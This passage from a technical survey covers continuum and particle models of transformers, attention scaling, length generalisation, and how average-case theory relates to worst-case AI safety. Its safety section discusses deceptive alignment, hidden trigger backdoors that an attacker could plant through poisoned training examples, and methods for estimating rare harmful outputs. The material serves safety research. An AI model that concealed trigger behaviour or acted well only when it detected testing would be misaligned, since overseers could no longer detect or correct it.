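which is Euler's method for the differential equation $dx/ds = F_s(x)$, with $s$ running from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. But the layers of an untrained network have independent random weights, so $F_\ell$ jumps from one layer to the next. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, worked out when these jumps matter in a network with only attention layers. If each layer has $H$ heads and one head's random part has variance $\sigma^2$, the accumulated noise has variance of about $\eta^2L\sigma^2/H$. For $\eta=1/L$ this is $\sigma^2/(LH)$, which vanishes as the network gets deeper and leaves an ordinary differential equation. For $\eta=1/\sqrt L$ it is $\sigma^2/H$ at every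 depth, so the limit is a stochastic equation. (The second case requires corrections that average to zero, because any steady part would grow like $\sqrt L$.)

Koubbi and colleagues describe networks before training. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, followed the $1/L$ case through training. In this analysis each layer averages over $M$ units, which can be neurons or attention heads, and the limit is

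$$\frac{dh}{ds} = \mathbb E\big[\phi(h, Z(s))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the output of one unit and $Z(s)$ is a random draw from the distribution of weights at depth $s$. One might expect the average to require wide layers, as in the mean-field limit, but it works even with $M=1$. In a very deep network the stream hardly moves over ten consecutive layers, so those layers act together like a single layer with ten times as many units.

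After a fixed number of training steps, the gap between the network and its limit is at most of order

$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}}.$$

The first term is the error of Euler's method and the second is the error from sampling a finite number of units. Chizat compares this to minibatch training, with $1/L$ as the learning rate and $M$ as the batch size. In an experiment with ten training examples, the error after 100 steps closely followed $0.15/L+0.22/\sqrt{LM}$. By that formula, a 100-layer network has an error of about 0.024 with one unit per layer and 0.004 with 100 units per layer.

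The limit probably describes real networks less accurately. When the residual stream has a large dimension $D$, the sampling term for feed-forward layers becomes $\sqrt{D/(LM)}$. With $L=100$ layers and $M=D$, this term is 0.1 times constants that depend on how long training lasts.

Chizat also mapped out how the starting size of each unit's contribution affects what a network with feed-forward layers learns:

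| Starting size | Equation for the stream | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| well below $\sqrt D/(LM)$ | ordinary | features change but are less varied |
| about $\sqrt D/(LM)$ | ordinary | features change substantially from the first step |
| between $\sqrt D/(LM)$ and $1/\sqrt{LM}$ | ordinary | lazy, with input weights that barely move |
| about $1/\sqrt{LM}$ | stochastic | probably lazy, but outside the theorems |

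At fixed width, the last row corresponds to the $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$ scaling, so the stochastic limit seems to involve layers whose features hardly change. Chizat cites experiments by Dey and colleagues (2025) in which transformers trained on language performed best with the $1/L$ scaling. This evidence favours the ordinary differential equation for trained networks, but doesn't settle the question.

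Correct scaling doesn't guarantee that a particular trained network varies smoothly with depth. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) showed in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* that the gap between a network and the differential equation need not shrink with depth if neighbouring layers compute very different functions. They also proved that gradient descent preserves smoothness across layers, but only for linear layers and a small initial loss. Chizat's limit needs a weaker form of smoothness, in which individual units can differ between layers as long as their distribution varies smoothly with depth.

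The evidence for language models is indirect. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a stochastic equation with few parameters approximates the paths of many texts through a trained model's layers. The researchers estimated the parameters from those same paths, so this is a fit rather than a prediction. Because the equation describes many paths together, it could also miss an abrupt change that a single layer makes on a few inputs. The transformers in the modular-addition experiments have too few layers for the limit to describe them.

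### Tokens as particles

In the many-token limit, theorists treat the tokens as particles that attract one another. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews this work using a stripped-down model. It has one head, no feed-forward blocks, and the identity matrix for $Q$, $K$ and $V$ in every layer. Normalisation keeps the tokens on a sphere of radius 1, and depth becomes time:

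$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j\Big).$$

The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the motion that would take the token off the sphere. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with the nearest ones weighted most. With infinitely many tokens, the list of tokens becomes a distribution over the sphere, which obeys the same kind of transport equation as the distribution of neurons in a wide layer. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) traces this limit to Sander and colleagues and its systematic development to Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet.

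The main theorem states that all the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, for any finite number of tokens in three or more dimensions and any $\beta\geq0$. In a network that reached this state, the tokens would no longer differ from one another.

A symmetric special case shows how long this takes. If every pair of tokens starts with the same inner product $\rho$, all pairs stay equal, and

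$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\big((n-1)\rho+1\big)}{e^\beta+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}.$$

For 32 tokens that start at right angles to one another, integrating this equation shows that $\rho$ reaches 0.999 at time 5.2 when $\beta=0$ and at about 180 when $\beta=9$. A large $\beta$ makes distant tokens have almost no effect on one another.

Tokens that start in separate groups therefore form several clusters first. Each group tightens within a time of about $\beta$, but the clusters then stay apart for a time exponential in $\beta$. The closest pair merges first, after a wait roughly proportional to $e^{\beta(1-c)}$, where $c$ is their inner product. With $\beta=9$, this factor is 90 for clusters 60 degrees apart and 8,100 for clusters at right angles. This produces a staircase like the one in saddle-to-saddle learning, but across layers instead of during training. A real network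 may end long before the last merger, so the intermediate clusters are probably more relevant than the final point. Like the attractors of a recurrent network, they could hold discrete information, but only until they merge.

How fast the remaining distance $1-\rho$ shrinks also depends on where the network normalises. The distance falls like $e^{-2t}$ if the network normalises after each attention step, and like $1/t^2$ if it normalises only the inputs to attention, as GPT and LLaMA models do. Ignoring constants, reaching 0.0001 takes 4.6 units of time in the first case and 100 in the second.

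The model leaves out most of what training produces. Koubbi and colleagues removed one simplification by giving every layer and head its own random weights, and found that clustering can still occur. But those weights are untrained, and their model has no feed-forward blocks. In Rigollet's review, the evidence from a trained model is a set of histograms showing that the inner products between tokens in ALBERT, a language model, move towards 1 in later layers. ALBERT is an easy case because it reuses the same weights in every layer. The theory has predicted a general tendency, but nobody has shown that the clusters in a trained transformer correspond to the states or symbols of a task.

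### How sharp should attention be in a long text?

Suppose one token's score, including the factor $\beta$, exceeds all the others by 5. Its weight is then $e^5/(e^5+n-1)$, which is 60 per cent among 100 tokens, 1.5 per cent among 10,000 and 0.015 per cent among a million. To keep relevant tokens from losing their influence on the average, engineers increase $\beta$ with the length of the text.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derived how fast it should grow when every pair of tokens has the same inner product $\rho$. Set $\beta=\gamma\ln n$. A token's own term in the sum is then $n^\gamma$, while the other tokens together contribute about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. The two balance at

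$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

When $\rho=0.5$, the threshold is 2. Below it, a single layer without the residual connection makes all the tokens point in the same direction as $n$ grows. Above it, each token attends only to itself, and the layer changes nothing. Exactly at the threshold, the layer raises the inner product from 0.5 to 0.8. Chen and colleagues proved that logarithmic growth is still right when the inner products vary within a fixed range, but they tested it only on artificial tokens.

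Other assumptions give different growth laws for $\beta$. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed the tokens at random on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. A token competes with the best match only if their scores are within about $1/\beta$ of each other, and about $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$ tokens are that close. For that number to stay near 1, $\beta$ must grow like $n^{2/(d-1)}$. With $d=65$, going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies $\beta$ by 1.24, whereas the logarithmic rule doubles it. In models with Gaussian scores, $\beta$ must grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$. Bruno and colleagues argue that these laws are compatible, because the right scale for $\beta$ depends on how closely the top scores are packed.

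Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turned this dependence into a formula based on the number of competitors within each distance of the top score. They also tested the power $\xi$ in $\beta\propto(\log n)^\xi$ on real models, and the logarithmic law, $\xi=1$, was not the best choice in either test. Qwen-7B-Chat, which uses $\xi=1$, predicted texts longer than its training window best with $\xi$ between 2 and 2.5. When they trained a small GPT model with a separate adjustable $\beta$ for each position, the learned values fitted $\xi$ between 0.4 and 0.5.

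Trained models don't seem to rely on a small, fixed number of tokens either. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measured how many of the most-attended tokens three models need to keep their prediction loss within 5 per cent of normal. When the context was eight times longer, the models needed 4.1 to 6.6 times as many.

### One flipped token

The spreading of attention limits what a transformer can compute. Consider one head reading from the last position of an $n$-token string. Suppose that all its scores, including $\beta$, lie between $-B$ and $B$, and that the vectors $Vx_j$ have length at most $R$. No token can then have a weight above

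$$\frac{e^B}{n\,e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{n}.$$

Now flip token $j$, somewhere before the last position. Let $m$ be the average that the head would output if token $j$ were missing. The actual output is $m+A_j(Vx_j-m)$, which is at most $2Re^{2B}/n$ away from $m$. That is true both before and after the flip, so the flip changes the output by at most

$$\frac{4R\,e^{2B}}{n}.$$

With $B=2$ and $R=1$, the limit is 0.22 for a thousand tokens and 0.0002 for a million.

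After any fixed number of layers, flipping one token changes the final logits by at most $C/n$, where $C$ doesn't depend on $n$. The flipped token's own vector may change completely, but it is only one of the $n$ vectors in the next average, and every other vector changes by only about $1/n$. Feed-forward blocks multiply these changes by at most a constant factor.

For parity, flipping any bit changes the correct answer, so the difference between the logits for "odd" and "even" must be positive on one string and negative on its neighbour. These two values are within about $C/n$ of each other, so both must be close to zero. The network can still be right on every string, but its confidence falls towards 50 per cent as strings get longer, and eventually a tiny rounding error can change the answer. Hahn (2020) proved this in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*.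 A recurrent network avoids the problem because it reads one bit at a time, so a single bit can change its whole state.

Chiang and Cholak (2022) replied in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* by constructing a transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. They then restored the confidence of its predictions with layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its spread and can magnify a difference of size $1/n$ to an ordinary size. Making attention sharper in longer texts also weakens the bound. If the scores grow like $\gamma\ln n$ times a number between $-B$ and $B$, the factor $e^{2B}$ becomes $n^{2\gamma B}$, and the bound no longer restricts anything once $\gamma B$ reaches $\frac12$. A head can then pick out a single important token, but parity depends on every token in the string.

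Training may not find these solutions, even though they exist. Hahn and Rofin proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of a long input sit at isolated points in weight space. A small change to the weights destroys the solution, so training tends towards less sensitive functions. Robust recurrent automata, by contrast, fill open regions of weight space. This fragility might also help explain why Ma's transformers kept losing parity after learning it, although their inputs were only 11 bits long.

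Adding up the effects of single flips also shows that changing a small fraction of the tokens in a long text changes the output only slightly, as long as the last token stays the same and the scores are bounded. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten and colleagues (2025) studied transformers whose position information stays within a compact set. They proved that any sequence such a transformer has learned to continue has a basin around it, and that the model continues other sequences in the basin like the learned one. It therefore can't learn two sequences that are too similar. They also report these effects in experiments at practical scale.

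### Programs that predict length generalisation

A different approach asks which discrete programs a transformer can carry out at every length. The most successful version is C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, then add and compare the counts. For example, this program checks whether brackets match:

```
opens  = number of "(" so far
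closes = number of ")" so far
error  = closes > opens
accept if opens = closes and no error has occurred so far
```

Attention can count brackets, because a head that weights all earlier tokens equally outputs the fraction of them that are opening brackets. No C-RASP program computes parity.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) connect such programs to learning. They consider a series of transformers with longer and longer context windows. For each window length $n$, the learner picks nearly the simplest transformer that is correct on every string up to length $n/2$. Simplicity is measured by a penalty on properties such as depth, precision and weight size. If one idealised transformer with an infinite window can do the task, then for large enough $n$ the chosen transformer is correct up to length $n$.

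The idealised transformer, called a Limit Transformer, is also an infinite object, but its parameters have a fixed number of bits. With bounded complexity and bounded precision, there are only finitely many possible algorithms. Every wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, so long enough training strings eliminate them all. The theory also keeps a discreteness that the particle model lacks, because it allows activations that jump from 0 to 1. A count that is ahead by a single bracket is therefore enough to decide an answer, and the $C/n$ bound doesn't apply.

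Experiments support the theory. Huang and colleagues report that it predicted both successes and failures across various algorithmic tasks and formal languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a fast procedure for deciding whether a finite automaton's task has a C-RASP program. Trained transformers handled strings much longer than those in training when the task had such a program, but their accuracy collapsed soon after the training length when it did not. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains such failures by noting that tasks outside a version of C-RASP with position information require a larger model or larger weights as the input grows.

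The flip-flop task, which only requires remembering the last value written, is simple for a recurrent network with attractors but can't be expressed in the language C-RASP. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* links this to the persistent errors that researchers have observed in transformers on the task.

C-RASP therefore does better on the prediction test than any continuous model of transformers described here, because it predicts before training whether a transformer will generalise to longer inputs on a particular task. It does less well on the other two tests. A program can exist for a task without the trained network using it, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) stresses that the guarantees assume an idealised learner that searches for the simplest transformer that fits, which ordinary gradient descent doesn't do.

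There is also no general error bound in terms of length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of, but says that no algorithm can calculate how long the training strings must be for every C-RASP task. For a version with finite precision, the required length can be exponential in the size of the program, although transformers in experiments often generalise from much shorter strings. A developer who finds a C-RASP program for a task therefore has good reason to expect success on longer inputs, but in general can't calculate how far testing must go.

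## Average-case theories and worst-case safety questions

When a developer can't calculate how far testing must go, a good test score describes only typical inputs, and safety questions are often about the others. This suggests an argument against relying on continuum models:

1. Some of the failures that matter most are rare and discrete, such as a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a certain trigger.
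2. Continuum theories predict averages.
3. A small average error does not limit the error on a given input.

The argument that continuum theories cannot certify that a network is safe is a good objection to relying on average loss, but it shows less about continuum models than it seems to.

### Rare triggers and near-ties

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives two reasons to worry about outputs too rare to appear in training. A deployed model may handle far more inputs than it saw in training, and inputs that were rare in training may become common, for example because attackers look for them. The paper's hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs of training and behaves well only when it finds them. If a trigger occurs in one query in a million, a test of 10,000 queries has a 1 per cent chance of including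 it, but a service that answers a billion queries will receive it about 1,000 times.

Failures can also be discrete because a language model must select one token at each step. Without random sampling (temperature zero), it always selects the token with the highest logit. If the logit for refusing a request is 5.00 and the logit for complying is 4.99, raising the second by 0.02 reverses the decision. Each selected token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an agent that starts with a different command may take entirely different actions afterwards. If each of 1,000 independent choices has a 0.1 per cent chance of being this close, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is. With random sampling at temperature 1, and ignoring all other tokens, the same change only moves the probability of complying from 49.75 to 50.25 per cent, though the agent still continues from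 whichever token is drawn.

Many harms are common, however. If an assistant gives bad medical advice in 2 per cent of conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will turn up about 20 cases, and a theory that predicts the average is useful. Even for rare harms, the important quantity is sometimes an average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the aggregate risk of $n$ queries as the chance that at least one of them produces a harmful output. If query $i$ does so with a small probability $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, then

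$$1-\prod_{i=1}^n(1-p_i)\;\approx\;1-e^{-n\bar p}.$$

If $\bar p$ is one in a million, a million queries carry a 63 per cent risk of at least one failure, even if no single query is especially dangerous. A theory that predicts $\bar p$ to within 0.001 isn't precise enough to distinguish one in a million from zero.

### What a small average error allows

Simon and colleagues write that the research they favour emphasises "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds", although they also want it to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. Simple arithmetic shows why the first doesn't deliver the second. Suppose that a predicted output is exactly right except on one input in a million, where it is off by 10. The mean squared error is

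$$10^{-6}\times10^2 = 0.0001,$$

the same as for a prediction that is off by 0.01 on every input.

The average error limits how often large errors occur. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, errors of 10 or more can affect at most one input in a million. On a small discrete task, the average also limits the worst case. Modular addition with $p=113$ has 12,769 equally likely inputs, so the error on any one of them is at most $\sqrt{12{,}769\times0.0001}$, or 1.13. For inputs of 100 random bits, the same calculation gives a bound of about ten trillion.

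Could a wide network hide such an error? Take a network that reads random bits, and give one neuron the job of detecting a secret pattern in 20 of them. With incoming weights of $\pm10$ and a suitable constant, the neuron computes

$$10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{number of matching bits}-19),$$

which is 10 if all 20 bits match and 0 otherwise. A random input matches once in $2^{20}$ tries, or about once in a million. In the mean-field scaling, the network's output is an average over its $N$ neurons. If no outgoing weight exceeds 100, this neuron adds at most $10\times100/N$ to the output, which is 0.1 for $N=10{,}000$. That could flip a near-tie, but it can't cause an error of 10. A hundred copies of the neuron can, and they make up only 1 per cent of the network.

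If no neuron's term exceeds $B$ before averaging, a fraction $\varphi$ of the neurons can shift the output by at most $\varphi B$. As the network gets wider, a single neuron's share falls to zero, but a group that makes up 1 per cent of the neurons stays at 1 per cent and appears as a small cluster in the limiting distribution. Evaluating the infinite network on the trigger input therefore reveals the error, but the average loss does not.

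Gradient descent would be slow to build such a group from random inputs, because the trigger contributes only about a millionth of the gradient. But an attacker can remove most of that obstacle by planting the trigger in one out of every hundred training examples.

A continuum limit can even come with a guarantee for every input. Draw $N$ neurons independently from the limiting distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the output on one given input misses the limit by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-Nt^2/(2B^2)}$. Adding this up over $M$ possible inputs shows that the chance of a miss on *any* of them is at most $\delta$ if

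$$N\;\geq\;\frac{2B^2}{t^2}\,\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

The bound depends on the number of inputs only through its logarithm. For all 30-bit inputs, with $B=1$, $t=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, 209 neurons are enough. With $B=1{,}000$, as in the trigger example, the bound rises to 209 million.

Continuum theories can therefore describe more than averages. The linear-time bound for modular addition also covered every input, and it applied to a trained network, though it was too loose to certify the network's answers. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent draws, which trained neurons are not. The inequality also bounds only the difference between the network and its limit, so a safety argument must separately show that the limit behaves safely.

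### Estimating rare outputs from samples

Another reply is that smooth mathematics can describe the tail of a distribution as well as its centre. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and asked how often a given token would get the highest logit. The true probabilities, which they measured with $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) samples, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each estimation method only $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls.

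Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more likely and then corrects for having done so. If $p$ is the original distribution,

$$\Pr(\text{rare output}) = \mathbb E_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{rare output on }x]\Big].$$

For the 20-bit trigger, suppose that each bit under $q$ matches with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The trigger then appears in 12 per cent of samples, each weighted by $(0.5/0.9)^{20}$, or 0.0000078. The product is about one in a million, which is the right answer. But someone has to find a suitable $q$ first. Wu and Hilton used the network's gradients to find theirs, and the trigger neuron has zero gradient until nearly every bit is right.

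The other two methods extrapolate from recorded activations or logits and don't require finding a triggering input. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns about 65,000 activations into about 4 billion artificial ones.

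Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The Gaussian fit did barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. A smooth fit can fail badly when the test inputs don't include the trigger. Suppose a dangerous token's logit is usually 8 below the highest, with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises it by 10. A test of 65,536 inputs has about a 6 per cent chance of including the trigger. If it doesn't, a Gaussian fit puts the token's probability at about $6\times10^{-16}$, more than a billion times too low.

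Importance sampling can also fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed to make it practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reran the comparison and found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which removes the zeros but isn't possible in practice. Quadratic logit decomposition never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

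Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more likely steps. At each step, it keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold for the next step. If half of the activations pass each time, thirty steps are enough to estimate a probability of about one in a billion. The method had less bias than quadratic logit decomposition, and its worst underestimates came from a poor fit to the tails of the activation distribution.

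Which method is better depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates and overestimates. Wu and Hilton's loss assigns 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high, so quadratic logit decomposition wins because it tends to overestimate. When the loss penalizes both kinds of error about equally, the newer method wins or ties. Wu and Hilton's loss seems more appropriate for catastrophic failures.

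Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour in larger models, mainly versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, even when the model would normally refuse. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities, $Q(n)$, grows with the number of queries $n$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that $-\ln Q(n)$ often falls as a power of $n$. For example, if the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000, then $-\ln Q(n)$ has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the forecast highest probability among 100,000 queries is about 1.7 per cent.

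In practice, they fitted this line to the ten highest values in a small test. For misuse, 86 per cent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, 72 per cent were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a log-normal curve fitted to all the values.

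These results usefully extend predictions to larger numbers of queries, whereas the scaling curves for skills extend them to larger models. But Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set and assumed that both draw queries from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks that assumption. A trigger that works by a separate mechanism, and that no test query comes near, would also not affect the ten highest values.

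### Calculating from the weights

ARC hopes to avoid this problem by calculating a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on samples. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's shift in 2025 towards the concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs this way than random sampling would reveal. ARC hopes this will help prevent catastrophic misalignment.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. One family of recurrent networks is trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network studied in this family has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, so its task is to identify the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

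ARC derived this figure from the weights. The network's decision depends on the sign of $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where the coefficients change from one region of the plane to another. In four of the six regions, checking which coefficient is larger proves that every answer is right. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, which tilts the boundary between the two answers slightly away from the line $x_0=x_1$. The errors fill two thin wedges, each about $1/4{,}096$ of a radian wide. Together they cover

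$$\frac{2/4{,}096}{2\pi}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of the plane. This is a much better result than an error rate alone, because it also locates the inputs on which the network fails.

Networks quickly get harder to understand as they grow. The next network has 32 parameters, and ARC thinks it more or less understands how it works. A third has 432 parameters and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Some of these track the largest number so far, or the largest when one position is left out. Most of the remaining neurons have denser connections, and the researchers couldn't use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy in a way that competes with sampling. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described producing such an estimate as surprisingly difficult for networks of this size.

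ARC has made more progress with wide networks whose weights are random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) pass an approximate distribution of activations through the layers in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They describe the distribution by its cumulants, which are the mean, the variance and a series of further numbers that measure how far it departs from a Gaussian. For a fixed depth and small enough errors, the best version of their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width.

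The advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. On networks of width 256, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Their relative error was below 30 per cent at probabilities of around one in 570,000, where that many samples would almost always give an estimate of zero. This is good evidence that a smooth approximation can describe rare events in a particular network.

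The trigger neuron shows why starting from the weights helps. Among 20 random bits, the number of matches has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.24. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation exceeds 19 about once in 35,000 draws. This estimate is about 30 times the true probability, but it still indicates a trigger that 65,536 samples would probably miss.

No such result exists for trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order departures from a Gaussian important, and that ARC's algorithm would need some form of advice about which ones to track. If researchers solve this, they could train a network directly against the estimate, teaching it to avoid a dangerous event that appears in no training example. ARC compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained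 networks to be much harder.

### What would justify discarding detail

One constructive reply is *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which proposes borrowing renormalisation, the methods physicists use to describe a system at one scale without tracking everything at smaller scales. Each step averages over some fine detail and then rescales what is left. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows from step to step and irrelevant if it shrinks.

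Adding random numbers is a simple example. We add two independent draws from the same distribution, divide the sum by $\sqrt2$, and repeat with the results. Each step multiplies the $k$-th cumulant by $2^{1-k/2}$, so the mean grows by a factor of 1.41, the variance stays the same, and the third and fourth cumulants shrink to 71 and 50 per cent of their previous values. Very different starting distributions therefore end up close to the same Gaussian.

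Irrelevant details can still determine the probabilities of rare events. For coin flips worth $+1$ or $-1$, each result after six steps combines 64 flips, and the fourth cumulant has shrunk from $-2$ to $-0.03$. The chance that all 64 flips are heads is $5\times10^{-20}$, but the Gaussian approximation puts the chance of a result at least that large at $6\times10^{-16}$, more than 10,000 times too high.

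Greenspan and colleagues therefore ask for something stronger, which they call separation of scales. A researcher first chooses an observable $X$, such as the lead of one logit over another, and an error budget $\varepsilon$. Let $c$ stand for the coarse features the description keeps and $d$ for the fine detail it discards. In symbols, the condition is

$$|X(c,d)-X(c,d')|\leq\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all possible }d\text{ and }d'.$$

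If the lead is greater than $\varepsilon$ for one setting of the detail, no other setting can reverse the choice. A coarse, continuous description would then support a claim about every input with those coarse features, including those with a rare trigger.

The condition is only as reliable as the method for deciding what counts as detail. Researchers often rank directions in a network's activations by variance and drop the smallest. A trigger direction that is active on one input in a million, with size 10, has a variance of about 0.0001, so this method would discard it early. Greenspan and colleagues instead define relevance by a direction's effect on the observable, which is safer. They also warn about "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under averaging but still affect large-scale behaviour. So far, their main advice is to choose observables carefully.

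The paper is a research agenda and doesn't certify any network. Physicists can prove separation of scales for many idealised systems, but the evidence for neural networks is only suggestive, such as the finding that some networks have a few strong patterns in their activations and a long tail of weak ones. Greenspan and colleagues propose, as future work, a toy model that shows how features combine across scales and a general tool for extracting such features from real networks. They expect rigorous guarantees first in toy models and accept that these may weaken in realistic ones. They also think a probabilistic statement about the discarded detail is a more reasonable aim than a strict bound on all of it, so the "worst-case" in the title is partly a goal they hope to reach.

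### Circuits are idealisations too

Discrete descriptions of networks have similar problems. A circuit diagram leaves out whatever its author judged unimportant, and researchers often check only its average accuracy. The cosine formula for modular addition, for example, explained 95 per cent of the variance in one transformer's logits. If a logit has a variance of 1, the unexplained 5 per cent could come entirely from an error of 10 on one input in 2,000. This hardly matters for modular addition, because a researcher can run every input. Researchers can't do that for a language model, so a circuit that explains a high percentage of the variance gives no more protection against rare failures than a low average loss does.

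Checking every input individually soon becomes impossible on larger tasks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens. Checking whole regions at once can cover infinitely many inputs, as it does for exact automata and for ARC's 10-parameter network. But ARC points out that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and it was already looking for symmetries to shorten the work for a network with 32 parameters.

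*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems. It also includes false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.
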